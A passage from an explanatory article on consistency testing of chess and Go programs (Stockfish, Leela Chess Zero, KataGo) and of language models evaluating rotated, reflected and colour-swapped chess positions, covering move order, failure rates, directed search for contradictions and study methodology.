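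The starting order of the moves matters less as the search gets deeper. Stockfish searches to a depth of one, then two, then three, and uses the results of each search to put promising moves first in the next. This replaces the arbitrary starting order with one based on search results, which should be similar for both boards.

### How much of the disagreement comes from move order?

Martin and colleagues tested this explanation with two modified versions of Stockfish. One sorted the legal moves in a fixed order. The other gave each move on the transformed board the same place in the list as its counterpart on the original board. They attributed a difference between the two boards' evaluations to move order if the modification made the evaluations exactly equal.

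The table gives their results for exchanged colours, with the gaps in pawns. The results for left-right reflections were nearly the same.

| Positions | Depth | Median gap | Mean gap | Differences explained by move order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 0.10 | 3.23 | 95.4% |
| Random | 20 | 0 | 3.66 | 10.0% |
| Lichess, no castling rights | 10 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 64.5% |
| Lichess, no castling rights | 20 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 4.9% |

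In random positions searched to a depth of 10, matching the move order removed almost every difference completely. This is strong evidence that move order caused those differences. It also suggests that Stockfish's evaluator gives the same score to both versions of a board, since otherwise reordering the moves would rarely bring a difference to exactly zero.

Not every small network has this property. Jahn writes in *Devlog of Leorik*, an account of his own chess engine, that a network of this type can't encode left-right symmetry. He changed his network's design to build the symmetry in.

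At a depth of 20, move order explains far less. Only 5–10% of the differences disappear completely, though the remaining difference is at most 0.4 pawns in about half of cases. Martin and colleagues' claim that move order explains most of the discrepancies is well supported only at a depth of 10.

When search depth increased from 10 to 20, the median gap shrank in both sets of positions, but the mean gap grew. The scores in most pairs moved closer together, but in a few they moved very far apart, usually because Stockfish had found a forced checkmate on one board and missed it on the other. An engine scores a forced mate as an enormous advantage, so a few such pairs are enough to raise the mean.

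Gaps of 100 pawns or more occurred in over 3% of the random positions and 0.4% of the Lichess positions. In the random positions, every such gap involved a mate that the engine found on only one board. Matching the move order reduced the gap to less than 0.4 pawns in about 45% of these random cases and 60% of the Lichess ones. The researchers could not explain the rest, about 2% of all random positions and 0.2% of all Lichess positions. From a sample, they suspect that in most of them one side is already winning easily.

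This probably helps explain why deeper search did so little for the original set of positions. A deeper search finds more mates, and when it finds a mate on only one of the two boards, a modest difference becomes a huge one.

### What Leela's network receives

Leela doesn't use alpha-beta pruning, so this explanation doesn't directly apply to it. Its failures on transformed boards are easier to understand by looking at the input to its neural network.

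Leela Chess Zero's documentation describes the input as 112 planes, each an 8-by-8 grid of numbers. A plane might have a 1 on every square with a knight and a 0 everywhere else. According to *File format training data?* (2018), a thread on the project's forum, the first six planes show the pieces of the side to move, whether that is White or Black, and the next six show the other side's pieces.

In *Input planes for neural network*, Balaz (2020) asked whether Leela turns the board between moves as AlphaZero does. A forum contributor replied that Leela's networks always train from White's perspective. When it is Black's turn, the program mirrors the board and switches the colours, then converts the network's suggested moves back.

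When the researchers swap the colours and the side to move, Leela swaps them back as it prepares the network's input, so the network receives nearly the same numbers for both boards. This almost certainly explains why Leela does so well on the mirroring check.

The inputs still aren't identical. *ChessLC0 / encoding_simple.py*, code that produces the 112 planes for a separate project, fills one plane with ones if Black is to move and zeros if White is. A network could learn to react to this even though the plane should make no difference, which may explain some of the remaining failures.

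Leela's usual input has no such protection against rotations and reflections. A typical Leela network processes the board with filters that each cover a three-by-three block of squares. A filter learns a separate weight for each square in the block, so rotating the board generally changes the result. The network could still learn in training that orientation doesn't matter on a pawnless board, but most positions in ordinary games have pawns, which usually make orientation matter.

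A small difference in the network's output can then grow during the search. If a good move gets a slightly lower weight on the rotated board, Leela visits it less often and may underrate it.

### Building symmetry into the input

Programmers can remove this kind of inconsistency by converting each set of equivalent boards to a single board before the network evaluates them. *Leapfrog*, which describes a way to compute endgame tables, calls this board the canonical representative. A pawnless position has up to eight equivalent versions by rotation and reflection. The program could, for example, rotate or reflect every board so that the king of the side to move is always in the same part of the board, with further rules to settle ties. All the versions would then give the network the same input.

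Leela has had a feature of this kind since 2020, when version 0.25 added an input format that allows board flips and rotations (Leela Chess Zero, *Lc0 v0.25 has been released*, 2020). According to the notes for a trial version, copied in the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, the format is meant to give trivially equivalent positions the same network input.

The input format also depends on the network, so installing a newer engine isn't enough to get the new format. *Convert Official Weights*, a guide for the lczerolens software library, which works with Leela's networks, shows a network whose file specifies the classical 112-plane input. An engine that supports the new format must still give such a network the old one.

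Fluri and colleagues used version 0.29 of the engine, which came after the new format, with a network labelled T807785. Their results make it very unlikely that this network used fully canonical input. If it had, all eight versions of a board would have been the same input, and a deterministic search would have evaluated them almost identically. But the evaluations differed by more than 0.05 on about a fifth of the positions.

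Canonical input can't help with forced moves or recommended moves, because the positions before and after a move are different. Those failures come from what the search finds. In the example where Leela recommends Re8, it first divides its 400 nodes among all of Black's options. After Re8, it can use all 400 on the new position, and it probably finds the danger because it examines White's best reply more closely. More search should help in such cases.

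### How quickly do Leela's failures decline?

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check on positions from human games, with Leela searching from 1 to 3,200 nodes. The table shows the percentage of positions on which its evaluations differed by more than each threshold in $q$.

| Nodes | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
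| 200 | 26.8% | 4.7% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 800 | 12.8% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% | <0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | <0.01% |

The first hundred nodes make the most difference to large gaps, making gaps above 0.25 about 22 times rarer and gaps above 0.5 about 46 times rarer. Progress is slower after that. An eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 nodes reduces the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

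Apart from the single-node result, the points lie close to a straight line when both the failure rate and the number of nodes are on logarithmic scales. This means that each doubling of the search divides the failure rate by roughly the same factor, or approximately

$$\text{failure rate} \propto (\text{nodes})^{-k}.$$

The results at 400 and 3,200 nodes give a $k$ of about 0.5 for gaps above 0.05 and about 0.9 for gaps above 0.25. Halving the failures therefore takes nearly four times as many nodes at the 0.05 threshold, but slightly more than twice as many at the 0.25 threshold.

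The decline at the lower threshold may be slow partly because evaluations drift harmlessly as a game approaches its result, and no amount of search should remove that drift. The larger gaps become rarer with more search but still occur at 3,200 nodes.

More search seems to reduce failures less for transformed boards than for recommended moves. In a smaller random sample with 1,600 nodes, 15.0% of the positions had gaps above 0.05 and 0.4% had gaps above 0.25, compared with 20.2% and 0.6% at 400 nodes. Quadrupling the search therefore reduced these failures by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5, while it reduced recommended-move failures by a factor of about 1.9 to 3.3 at the same thresholds. The comparison is rough, since the smaller experiment may have used fewer transformations. But the result makes sense if the network is sensitive to the board's orientation, because every new node adds another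 estimate from the same network.

### Better evaluation or more search?

Comparing the classical and neural versions of Stockfish is another way to separate the effect of search from that of the evaluator. At equal strength, the classical version was more consistent. Its hand-written formula might have been more consistent in itself, or searching many more nodes might have corrected the formula's mistakes.

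To find out, Fluri and colleagues gave the classical version the same 81,000 nodes as the neural version. With equal nodes, the neural version would win a large majority of their games. The table compares the percentages of positions with gaps above 0.25.

| Check | Neural, 81,000 nodes | Classical, 81,000 nodes | Classical, matched for strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended moves | 5.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
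| Position mirroring | 4.7% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Forced moves | 2.8% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Board transformations | 3.6% | 12.4% | 1.2% |

When both versions search the same number of nodes, the classical version loses most of its advantage. It does about as well as the neural version on recommended moves and mirroring, but much worse on forced moves and board transformations. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than a well-trained evaluator. The forced-move and transformation results suggest that the evaluator matters too.

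The paper's description of the set-up repeatedly gives 4.1 million nodes for the strength-matched classical version, but its discussion of the equal-node experiment gives 1,400k, or 1.4 million. The second figure looks like 4,100k with two digits swapped, so 4.1 million is probably correct. That is about 50 times as many nodes as the classical version had in the equal-node test. If 1.4 million is correct, it had about 17 times as many, which doesn't change the conclusion.

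If the larger figure is right, fifty times as much search cut classical Stockfish's gaps above 0.25 to about a third on recommended moves, mirroring and forced moves, and to about a tenth on board transformations. More search reduced these transformation failures much more than it reduced Leela's. This fits the idea that Stockfish's contradictions come largely from shortcuts in its search, while Leela's come partly from its network.

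When the two versions search the same number of nodes, they are inconsistent about equally often on the recommended-move and mirroring tests, even though one is much stronger. Fluri and colleagues point out that an engine can "fail consistently", for example by making the same mistake on the original board and its mirror image.

### Feature or bug?

Martin and colleagues conclude that Stockfish's disagreements with itself result from how its search works, not from a bug. They found no code that does something its programmers didn't intend. The search has to examine moves in some order, and at the start it has little information for choosing that order.

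They could patch Stockfish to use matching orders on equivalent boards, but they advise against it because the patch would slow the engine down without making it play meaningfully better. They also argue that an engine is meant to give a good evaluation at the end of its search, and that nobody should expect accuracy at every earlier depth.

The example with moves A and B supports their case against a patch. A patched engine might examine A first on both boards and return +0.5 each time. The contradiction would disappear, but the engine would still miss the winning combination. Examining B first on both boards would fix this position, but the same rule would put the wrong move first in others.

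The disagreement still matters to someone using the engine, because the score of +0.5 in this example is wrong. The search missed something, even though the code worked as intended. Shortcuts make Stockfish strong by letting it look much further ahead in the same time, but they occasionally cause a bad evaluation. Calling this a feature explains where the error comes from, but it doesn't make either evaluation more accurate.

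Martin and colleagues also write that tests at a depth of 10 may produce "false violations". The term is fair if a violation means a fault that a programmer should repair, but misleading if it implies that the two evaluations are compatible. In the Carlsen position, the engine rates the advantage as slight or decisive depending on which colour has it.

The researchers say they found no evidence of such discrepancies in realistic positions at large depths. Whether the Carlsen position is a counterexample depends on what counts as large. It comes from a real game, and the gap appears at depth 20, slightly deeper than the 18 that one interviewed player mentioned for Chess.com. In *Metamorphic Testing, Reproducibility, and a Curious Chess Engine Mystery*, his own account of the replication, Mathieu Acher expresses more concern about this case than the paper does. He writes that many of the discrepancies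 at depth 10 are debatable but that "this one stands out", and that the two evaluations should have been identical at such a depth.

The size of a gap also doesn't determine how much it matters. The players Martin and colleagues interviewed said that a change of 0.3 pawns can be significant in a quiet position, while in a chaotic one even a loss of five pawns may be acceptable if a human opponent is unlikely to find the right moves. A gap between two winning evaluations may have no practical consequence, but one between a slight advantage and a decisive one could lead a player to prepare the wrong opening or misjudge a past game. A user who analyses only one of the two boards gets no warning of the gap.

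## How are failures found when random testing rarely meets them?

Leela's evaluations before and after its recommended move differ by more than 0.5 on only about 0.03% of middlegame positions. A tester who draws positions at random could check thousands without finding one. If failures occur at a rate $p$ and the tester draws $n$ positions independently, the chance of missing every failure is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that number has to fall to 0.05:

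$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

At a failure rate of 0.03%, the tester needs about 10,000 positions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Testing 3,300 positions, which contain one failure on average, gives only a 63% chance. Forced moves produce gaps above 0.5 at a rate of about 0.01%, so the tester needs 30,000 positions for the same 95% chance. Leela's rarest failures are gaps above 1.0. If one recommended move in 400,000 had such a gap, the tester would need 1.2 million positions, three times as many as Fluri and colleagues used.

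### What a clean run shows

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. In 400,000 mirrored positions, Leela's two evaluations never differed by more than 0.75. If larger differences occurred in more than 3 in 400,000 positions, or about one in 133,000, a sample of this size would have had at least a 95% chance of containing one.

At 25 middlegame moves per game, a rate of one in 133,000 is one failure in about 5,300 games, so a website that analysed a million games could meet nearly 190 failures. An earlier version of the same paper reported at least one mirroring gap above 0.75, also in a run of 400,000 positions. The two runs may have differed in more than the positions drawn, but the later run's clean result was clearly not the only one possible.

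The limit also depends on how the tester chose the positions. The formula assumes independent draws, but positions from the same game often resemble each other, so 400,000 of them may contain less information than 400,000 independent positions would. Even an independent sample from master games would give no information about positions that masters never reach.

Fluri and colleagues expect random testing to find fewer failures as systems improve. Contradictions may become so rare that only a directed search, which uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next inputs, can find them. In theory, a program can eventually find any inconsistency that is quick to verify, but it is unclear whether it can find the important ones in a reasonable time.

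### Evolving a contradictory board

For chess, the researchers used a genetic algorithm to search for pawnless boards that Leela evaluates differently after a 180-degree rotation. The algorithm repeatedly keeps the best candidates, combines them and makes random changes.

1. **Start.** The algorithm generates a population of 1,000 random boards like those in the board-transformation check, where both sides have the same pieces.
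2. **Measure fitness.** Leela evaluates each board and its rotated version. The difference between the two evaluations is the board's fitness, so a worse contradiction means a fitter board.
3. **Select.** Boards compete in tournaments. Each tournament takes a random group, apparently 10% of the population, and the board with the largest gap goes through.
4. **Cross over.** The algorithm pairs the selected boards at random and exchanges some of their pieces. For example, if both players have a knight on one board and both have a bishop on the other, the two knights can change places with the two bishops. Each side still has the same set of pieces afterwards.
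5. **Mutate.** Each board then undergoes one random change. The algorithm may move a piece to an empty square, make a legal move without a capture, change whose turn it is, replace one type of piece for both players, or rotate or reflect the whole board.
6. **Repeat.** This continues for 20 generations, or fewer if the algorithm meets a condition for stopping early. The search then restarts with 1,000 new random boards, until it has analysed 50,000 positions in total.

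Rotating a board by a quarter turn can be a useful mutation even though it doesn't change who is winning. Leela's network is sensitive to orientation, so its evaluations of the new board and that board's 180-degree rotation can differ by more than its evaluations of the old pair did.

The algorithm needs only Leela's evaluations, so it would work on an engine whose inner workings are secret. Access to those workings can make a search more efficient. For example, the researchers used a legal model's inner workings to find which fact it gave the most weight, then reworded that fact.

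### Nine times as many failures, or forty?

The researchers compared this search with a random sample of 50,000 boards, with Leela searching 1,600 nodes for each evaluation. The earlier version of the paper gives these percentages of boards with gaps above each threshold:

| Search | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.08% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |
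| Directed | 9.3% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0% |

The advantage of directed search over random testing grows with the size of the gap, from a factor of 2.5 at the lowest threshold to 40 at a threshold of 0.5. The factor of 40 is based on only five random failures (0.01% of 50,000 boards).

The later version of the paper claims an improvement of up to nine times over random sampling. In its three directed runs, 0.2% to 0.5% of boards had gaps above 0.5, compared with 0.05% in the random sample. The directed results are similar to the earlier 0.4%, so the claimed improvement shrank mainly because the random sample now contained about five times as many large failures. Random sampling found more small gaps than directed search did, with gaps above 0.05 on 15.0% of boards.

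Between the two versions of the paper, the random failure rate at 1,600 nodes rose four to five times, from 3.7% to 15.0% at a threshold of 0.05, from 0.08% to 0.4% at 0.25, and from 0.01% to 0.05% at 0.5. The number of transformations probably explains the increase. The ordinary board-transformation check takes the largest of seven gaps, which can produce up to about seven times as many failures as measuring one, while the directed search tries only the 180-degree rotation. A different engine or network is an unlikely cause, because the results of the ordinary seven-transformation check at 400 nodes hardly changed (19.1% and 20.2% above 0.05).

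The first random sample therefore probably used one transformation per board and the second used seven, though the paper doesn't specify this. If so, the figure of nine understates the benefit of directed search. Comparing the later directed runs with the earlier random sample gives an advantage of roughly 20 to 50 times for gaps above 0.5.

Even so, more failing boards may not mean more distinct faults. A full run of 20 generations with 1,000 boards each uses 20,000 positions, so the budget covers only two and a half runs unless some stop early. Each generation inherits pieces from the successful boards before it, so a few hundred failures could be variations on a handful of ancestors. The spread between the three runs also suggests that many failures are related. If the runs differed only in their random starting boards, the number of independent failures would rarely vary from about 100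 in one run to 250 in another.

For the same reason, 0.4% does not estimate how often Leela fails, and the 3/p rule does not apply to evolved boards. A directed search that found nothing would put no limit on the failure rate, because it might have searched in the wrong places.

### Meaningless stones in Go

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) searched for failures on pairs of Go boards that are nearly equivalent, whereas a rotated chessboard is exactly equivalent to the original. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones to surround territory, and adding a stone where one player already has secure territory often changes nothing that matters. The researchers added one or two such stones to positions from real games and looked for cases where a strong program then misjudged the position or chose a losing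 move.

In one example, Black can capture a group of white stones, and KataGo, playing Black, finds the right move. After the researchers add two stones near the edges of the board, KataGo instead saves four of its own stones and gives up the much larger gain. It had run 50 simulations, which are passes of the same kind of tree search that Leela uses.

No rule of Go guarantees that the two boards have the same value, so the researchers used KataGo's large network, with 800 simulations, as an "examiner". They required its estimates of the winning chances on the two boards to be within 10 percentage points of each other. They also required each added stone to have no more effect than passing the turn, within the same margin.

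The added stones might also cause errors in the examiner's evaluation, since it relies on the same kind of neural network. The researchers therefore took the examiner's top move on the original board, played it on the altered board, and had the examiner evaluate the result. If this gave the player making the move a higher winning chance than the examiner's own search of the altered board, they used the higher figure.

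A changed move wasn't enough to count as a mistake, since a position can have several good moves. By the examiner's evaluation, the program's move on the original board had to lower its chance of winning by at most 15 percentage points, and its new move on the altered board had to lower it by at least 50. The old move also had to remain good on the altered board, and the new one had to be bad on the original.

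This method identifies which answer is wrong, but it relies on the judgement of a stronger program, which the chess checks don't need.

Three amateur players also reviewed 100 randomly chosen examples to test whether people could recognise the mistakes. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and accepted the rest after longer thought and discussion. They could confirm every losing move the program had played without search, but only 70% of those it had played with search, because these mistakes were subtler. The examiner's assessment is the only evidence that the other 30% were mistakes.

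### How the Go search worked

A typical game gave the researchers about 600,000 altered boards to consider, and running the examiner on all of them would have taken too long. For errors in the estimated winning chance, they found a cheap way to discard most candidates. Let $v$ be the tested program's estimate, $V$ the examiner's, $s$ the original board and $s'$ the altered one. A failure requires $v(s')$ to differ from $V(s')$ by at least 0.5, while $V(s')$ may differ from $V(s)$ by at most 0.1. It follows that

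$$|v(s')-V(s)| \;\ge\; |v(s')-V(s')| - |V(s)-V(s')| \;\ge\; 0.5-0.1 = 0.4.$$

The examiner has already evaluated the original board, so checking this condition takes only one evaluation by the tested program. This check eliminates more than 99% of the altered boards. The researchers also worked backwards from the end of each game. A stone that matters late in the game usually matters earlier too, so once they found one, they could skip it in earlier positions. Together, these shortcuts usually made the search more than 100 times faster than checking everything.

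The table shows the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in which the search found at least one failure by KataGo with one or two added stones.

| KataGo's simulations | Wrong winning chance | Losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network only) | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

The paper's abstract gives 58% for losing moves, but the detailed results give 68% for moves and 58% for winning chances.

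These success rates are shares of games, so they can't be compared with Leela's failure rates, which are shares of positions. A game counts as a success if the search finds one failure among some 600,000 boards. If failures were independent, a failure rate of about one board in 700,000 would produce a 58% success rate. More simulations made failures much harder to find. The search for wrong winning chances evaluated about 1,000 boards per game with KataGo's network alone, and about 76,000 with 50 simulations.

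The networks receive recent moves as well as the current board, and Lan and colleagues found that the networks relied too heavily on the last move, which was now a meaningless stone. When the researchers averaged the network's suggestions over two orderings of the recent moves, the success rate for a single added stone fell from 84% to 58%. With two stones it fell only from 100% to 89%, so move order explains only part of the problem.

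### Do unnatural positions matter?

The chess player who questioned Leela's strength also pointed out that Leela learns from moves in games, and that some of the random pawnless boards would be unlikely to arise in one. Optimisation can produce even less likely boards, because it favours any board that confuses the engine, however strange. Someone who uses Leela to study ordinary games may never see a similar board. The Go positions are closer to real play, but Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not systematically lead a program into them during a game.

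One reason to take such positions seriously is that the rules apply to every legal board. Lan and colleagues note that a human can play Go from any legal position, and they propose their altered boards as a test of how well a program generalises. They also suggest using the failures as training data. Failures that amateurs can easily recognise are especially useful because they show that the program lacks something simple, not just that the position is hard.

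An opponent may also choose positions because the program handles them badly, and a low failure rate on ordinary games offers little protection against this. Fluri and colleagues note that other researchers have defeated strong Go programs with simple strategies designed to beat them.

For someone analysing master games, though, the random samples from those games are a better guide, and an evolved board with no pawns adds little. A directed search could be more relevant to that user if it started from master-game positions and changed them only through plausible legal moves. The existing algorithm's mutations include legal moves, but it applies them to random boards, and its other mutations can put a piece on any empty square.

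## Do language models fail the same chess checks?

General-purpose language models can also evaluate chess positions, but much less accurately than engines. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested six of them with checks like those used on Leela and Stockfish. The models gave inconsistent answers on every check. They failed almost every time on rotated boards, often because they misread where the pieces stood.

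The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Turbo and DeepSeek Chat. None of them is superhuman at chess. The most accurate, Claude, differed from Stockfish by 330 centipawns on average, which is more than the value of a knight or a bishop.

### The tests

The models received most positions in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), the standard way to write a chess position as a line of text. FEN lists the board row by row from Black's side, with capital letters for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. The models had to return a score in centipawns, always from White's point of view.

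There were seven test sets of 500 items each. Four contain pairs of equivalent positions:

- a pawnless board and the same board rotated by 180 degrees, which should get the same score
- a board and its left-right reflection, which should also get the same score
- a board and its copy with the colours exchanged, which should get opposite scores
- a position in FEN and the same position as an English list of pieces and squares, which should get the same score

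The other three sets contain positions one move apart, positions with a forced move, and illegal positions.

The researchers used Stockfish 16.1 as the reference. It searched only to a depth of 10 or 12, where it can give inconsistent evaluations, so they kept only pairs of positions whose two evaluations differed by at most 60 centipawns for exchanged colours or 80 for rotations. Because this filter guarantees that Stockfish passes, the study can't compare the models' failure rates with an engine's.

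If $P'$ is the position $P$ with the colours exchanged, the scores $E(P)$ and $E(P')$ should be opposite, so the size of the disagreement is $|E(P) + E(P')|$.

| | $E(P)$ | $E(P')$ | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | −447 | +425 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −450 | −450 | 900 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | −280 | −280 | 560 |
| DeepSeek Chat | −150 | +150 | 0 |

Claude's first score is almost the same as Stockfish's. But in the second position White has the advantage that Black had in the first, and Claude still favours Black. Stockfish is a stronger evaluator, so the tester can use its scores to tell that Claude's second score is the wrong one. DeepSeek passes, although its estimate of the advantage is only about a third of Stockfish's.

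### The results

Hu and colleagues counted a pair as consistent if the disagreement was at most 300 centipawns. The table gives the percentage of all 500 pairs that met this generous standard.

| Model | Rotation | Reflection | Exchanged colours | FEN and English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8% | 73.2% | 71.0% | 97.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2% | 65.2% | 75.4% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.6% | 76.0% | 77.4% | 93.0% |
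| Kimi K2 Turbo | 9.0% | 71.0% | 50.0% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6% | 27.2% | 32.2% | 59.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.6% | 42.8% | 34.0% | 54.2% |

Gemini and Grok did clearly worse than the others on the last three tests. The differences among the other four models are less reliable. When the researchers varied the threshold from 200 to 500 centipawns and counted only pairs with two usable scores, the ranking of those four changed, and they stayed within 6.6 percentage points of one another.

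### How missing answers hid the failures

A pair fails the rotation test if the model gives two scores that are too far apart, claims a forced checkmate that Stockfish did not find, or gives no score.

| Model | Within 300 | More than 300 apart | Mate claimed | One or both scores missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 14 | 352 | 9 | 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 32 | 274 | 178 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 24 | 258 | 210 |
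| Kimi K2 Turbo | 45 | 42 | 68 | 345 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 32 | 178 | 272 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 53 | 51 | 9 | 387 |

The average disagreement can include only the pairs in the first two columns, because a missing score gives no number to average and a mate score such as 30,000 is a code rather than a measured advantage. The average covers 366 pairs for GPT-5.1 but only 48 for Claude.

The first version of the paper relied on such averages. It reported a mean rotation error of 627 centipawns for Claude, the lowest of the six models, and 2,531 for GPT-5.1, the highest. It described Claude as having "superior spatial generalization" and GPT-5.1 as a "brittle specialist". But Claude's average looked better because it left out most of Claude's failures. By the same measure, a model that scored one pair perfectly and refused the other 499 would have an average error of zero. The revised version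 counts every pair and finds almost no difference between the two models, with Claude consistent on 16 of the 500 pairs and GPT-5.1 on 14.

Two claims of mate for the same side agree with each other even if both are wrong, so a pair with mate claims on both boards may not be a contradiction. The paper's totals imply that at least 174 of Claude's 274 pairs and at least 201 of DeepSeek's 258 had a mate claim on only one board, so most of these pairs were contradictions. The totals are not enough to tell whether this was also true for Gemini.

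Many of the missing scores were refusals. The prompt told the models to check first whether the position was legal and to give no score if it wasn't. All the boards in the rotation set were legal, but the six models together declined to score 1,367 of 3,000 rotated boards, compared with 355 of the same boards before rotation. Most of these refusals called the position illegal, often claiming that one side had two kings.

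DeepSeek rejected only 44.2% of the positions that really were illegal, so these refusals don't reflect a strict grasp of the rules. It gave White a winning score in one illegal position where a white pawn stood on White's own back row, which no white pawn can reach. Gemini did best on this test, rejecting 96.0%.

Other scores were missing for technical reasons. Across the study, 455 calls to Kimi failed because of rate limits and timeouts, and 144 calls to Gemini reached the output limit before producing an answer. Counting these as inconsistent penalises the model for something other than its chess, but leaving them out can overstate its consistency. When colours were exchanged, Kimi was consistent on 50% of all pairs and on 59% of those with two ordinary scores. Hu and colleagues recommend reporting the outcome of every query alongside any average.

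### A position written backwards

The likely cause of the rotation failures is easiest to see in the notation. Suppose White has a king and a rook on their starting squares, and Black has only a king. In FEN, the board before and after a 180-degree rotation is:

`4k3/8/8/8/8/8/8/R3K3`

`3K3R/8/8/8/8/8/8/3k4`

The second line is the first one read backwards. In most games Black's pieces come near the start of the line and White's near the end, and rotation reverses this. A left-right reflection reverses only the order within each row. Exchanging the colours swaps capital and lowercase letters and reverses the order of the rows, so Black's pieces still tend to come first. The models did far better on the reflection and colour-exchange tests than on rotation.

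Hu and colleagues suggest that the models learned from huge numbers of game records and depend on patterns in how people usually write positions. Nothing in a language model's design links the two lines above. A tokenizer cuts the text into chunks before the model receives it, so the model doesn't get the board one square at a time. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives an example in which three neighbouring white pawns form a single chunk while other pieces get one each.

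A chess engine starts from the correct position because its program puts every piece on the right square. Its contradictions arise later, when it evaluates that position, and more search can correct some of them. But a language model that has put a second king on the board is evaluating the wrong position.

Notation can't be the whole explanation, though, because four of the six models gave nearly the same score for a position in FEN and in English. The positions in that set were also closer to normal play, and the English version used the same square names as ordinary chess writing. The models may have trouble with unfamiliar arrangements of pieces in any format. Describing the rotated boards in English would help separate the two explanations, but the study did not include that test.

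Other experiments give some support to both. *LLM CHESS* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini did 15% better when the board used plain letters instead of chess symbols, but the change made little difference to Grok 3 Mini. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) reports that models made fewer illegal moves when they wrote moves in the notation people use than in the one engines use, probably because the notation people use is more common in training text. In *ChessArena* (2025), models including GPT-4.1 could read the pieces from FEN accurately, which suggests that the notation itself isn't hard for them.

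Some of the evidence on familiarity comes from small models. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained two versions of the same small language model on chess positions and tested both on checkmate puzzles. The version trained on 13 million puzzle positions gave a legal move 98.5% of the time. The version trained on about 55,000 positions from engine games did so only 28.3% of the time, although the rules are the same in both kinds of position. The second version also had far less training, so the type of position may not account for the whole difference.

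### How far the results can be trusted

The models' general weakness at chess makes the smaller failures hard to interpret. If a model's scores are typically wrong by 300 centipawns or more, two of those scores will often differ by that much even if the model has no particular problem with symmetry. The researchers also asked about each position only once, so they can't tell how much a score would vary if the model were given the same board again. Fluri and colleagues avoided this problem by running Leela deterministically.

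In 223 of the 500 rotated pairs, the two positions were not strictly equivalent because the original had castling rights that the rotated one lacked. The only evidence that this made little difference comes from Stockfish's shallow search. Still, the missing castling rights can't explain the overall result. Even if all 53 of Grok's consistent pairs were among the 277 strictly equivalent ones, it would have been consistent on only 19% of those.

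The rotation positions were also strange before they were rotated. The researchers made them by playing random moves and then removing the pawns, so part of the failure may come from the positions themselves. But refusals jumped after rotation, which shows that the rotation itself caused much of the failure. Two other sets, one of positions a move apart and one of positions with a forced move, included some positions from games of atomic chess, a variant in which captures blow up neighbouring pieces.

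The Stockfish reference can miss a forced mate. In one forced-move position, Stockfish gave Black an advantage of 637 centipawns at depth 12 but found a forced mate at depth 18. Gemini and DeepSeek had both claimed a mate for Black, so a mate claim that looks unfounded at the reference depth may be right.

### Tests of newer models

Stronger models have appeared since, but the 2026 studies of newer models test related abilities and do not repeat the chess rotation test. On the mate-in-one puzzles in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 scored 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 16% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 12%.

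In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for moves in well-known opening positions and in positions with randomly placed pieces. With reasoning set to the minimum, Gemini 3 Flash gave illegal moves in 0.2% of the familiar positions and 51.6% of the random ones. Claude Opus 4.6's rates were 2.2% and 72.0%, though these include answers that were not valid chess notation. More reasoning reduced the average value GPT-5 lost per move by 72%, but in random positions it still lost about three pawns' worth per move. Five of the six models in the rotation test answered without reasoning, so they might have done better with it.

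In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti tested models on the same positions under ordinary and atomic rules, choosing positions where the best move in ordinary chess is a blunder in atomic chess. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their winning chances under atomic rules as under ordinary ones. This again suggests that the models rely on familiar patterns, but the test isn't a consistency check, because the right answer changes with the rules.

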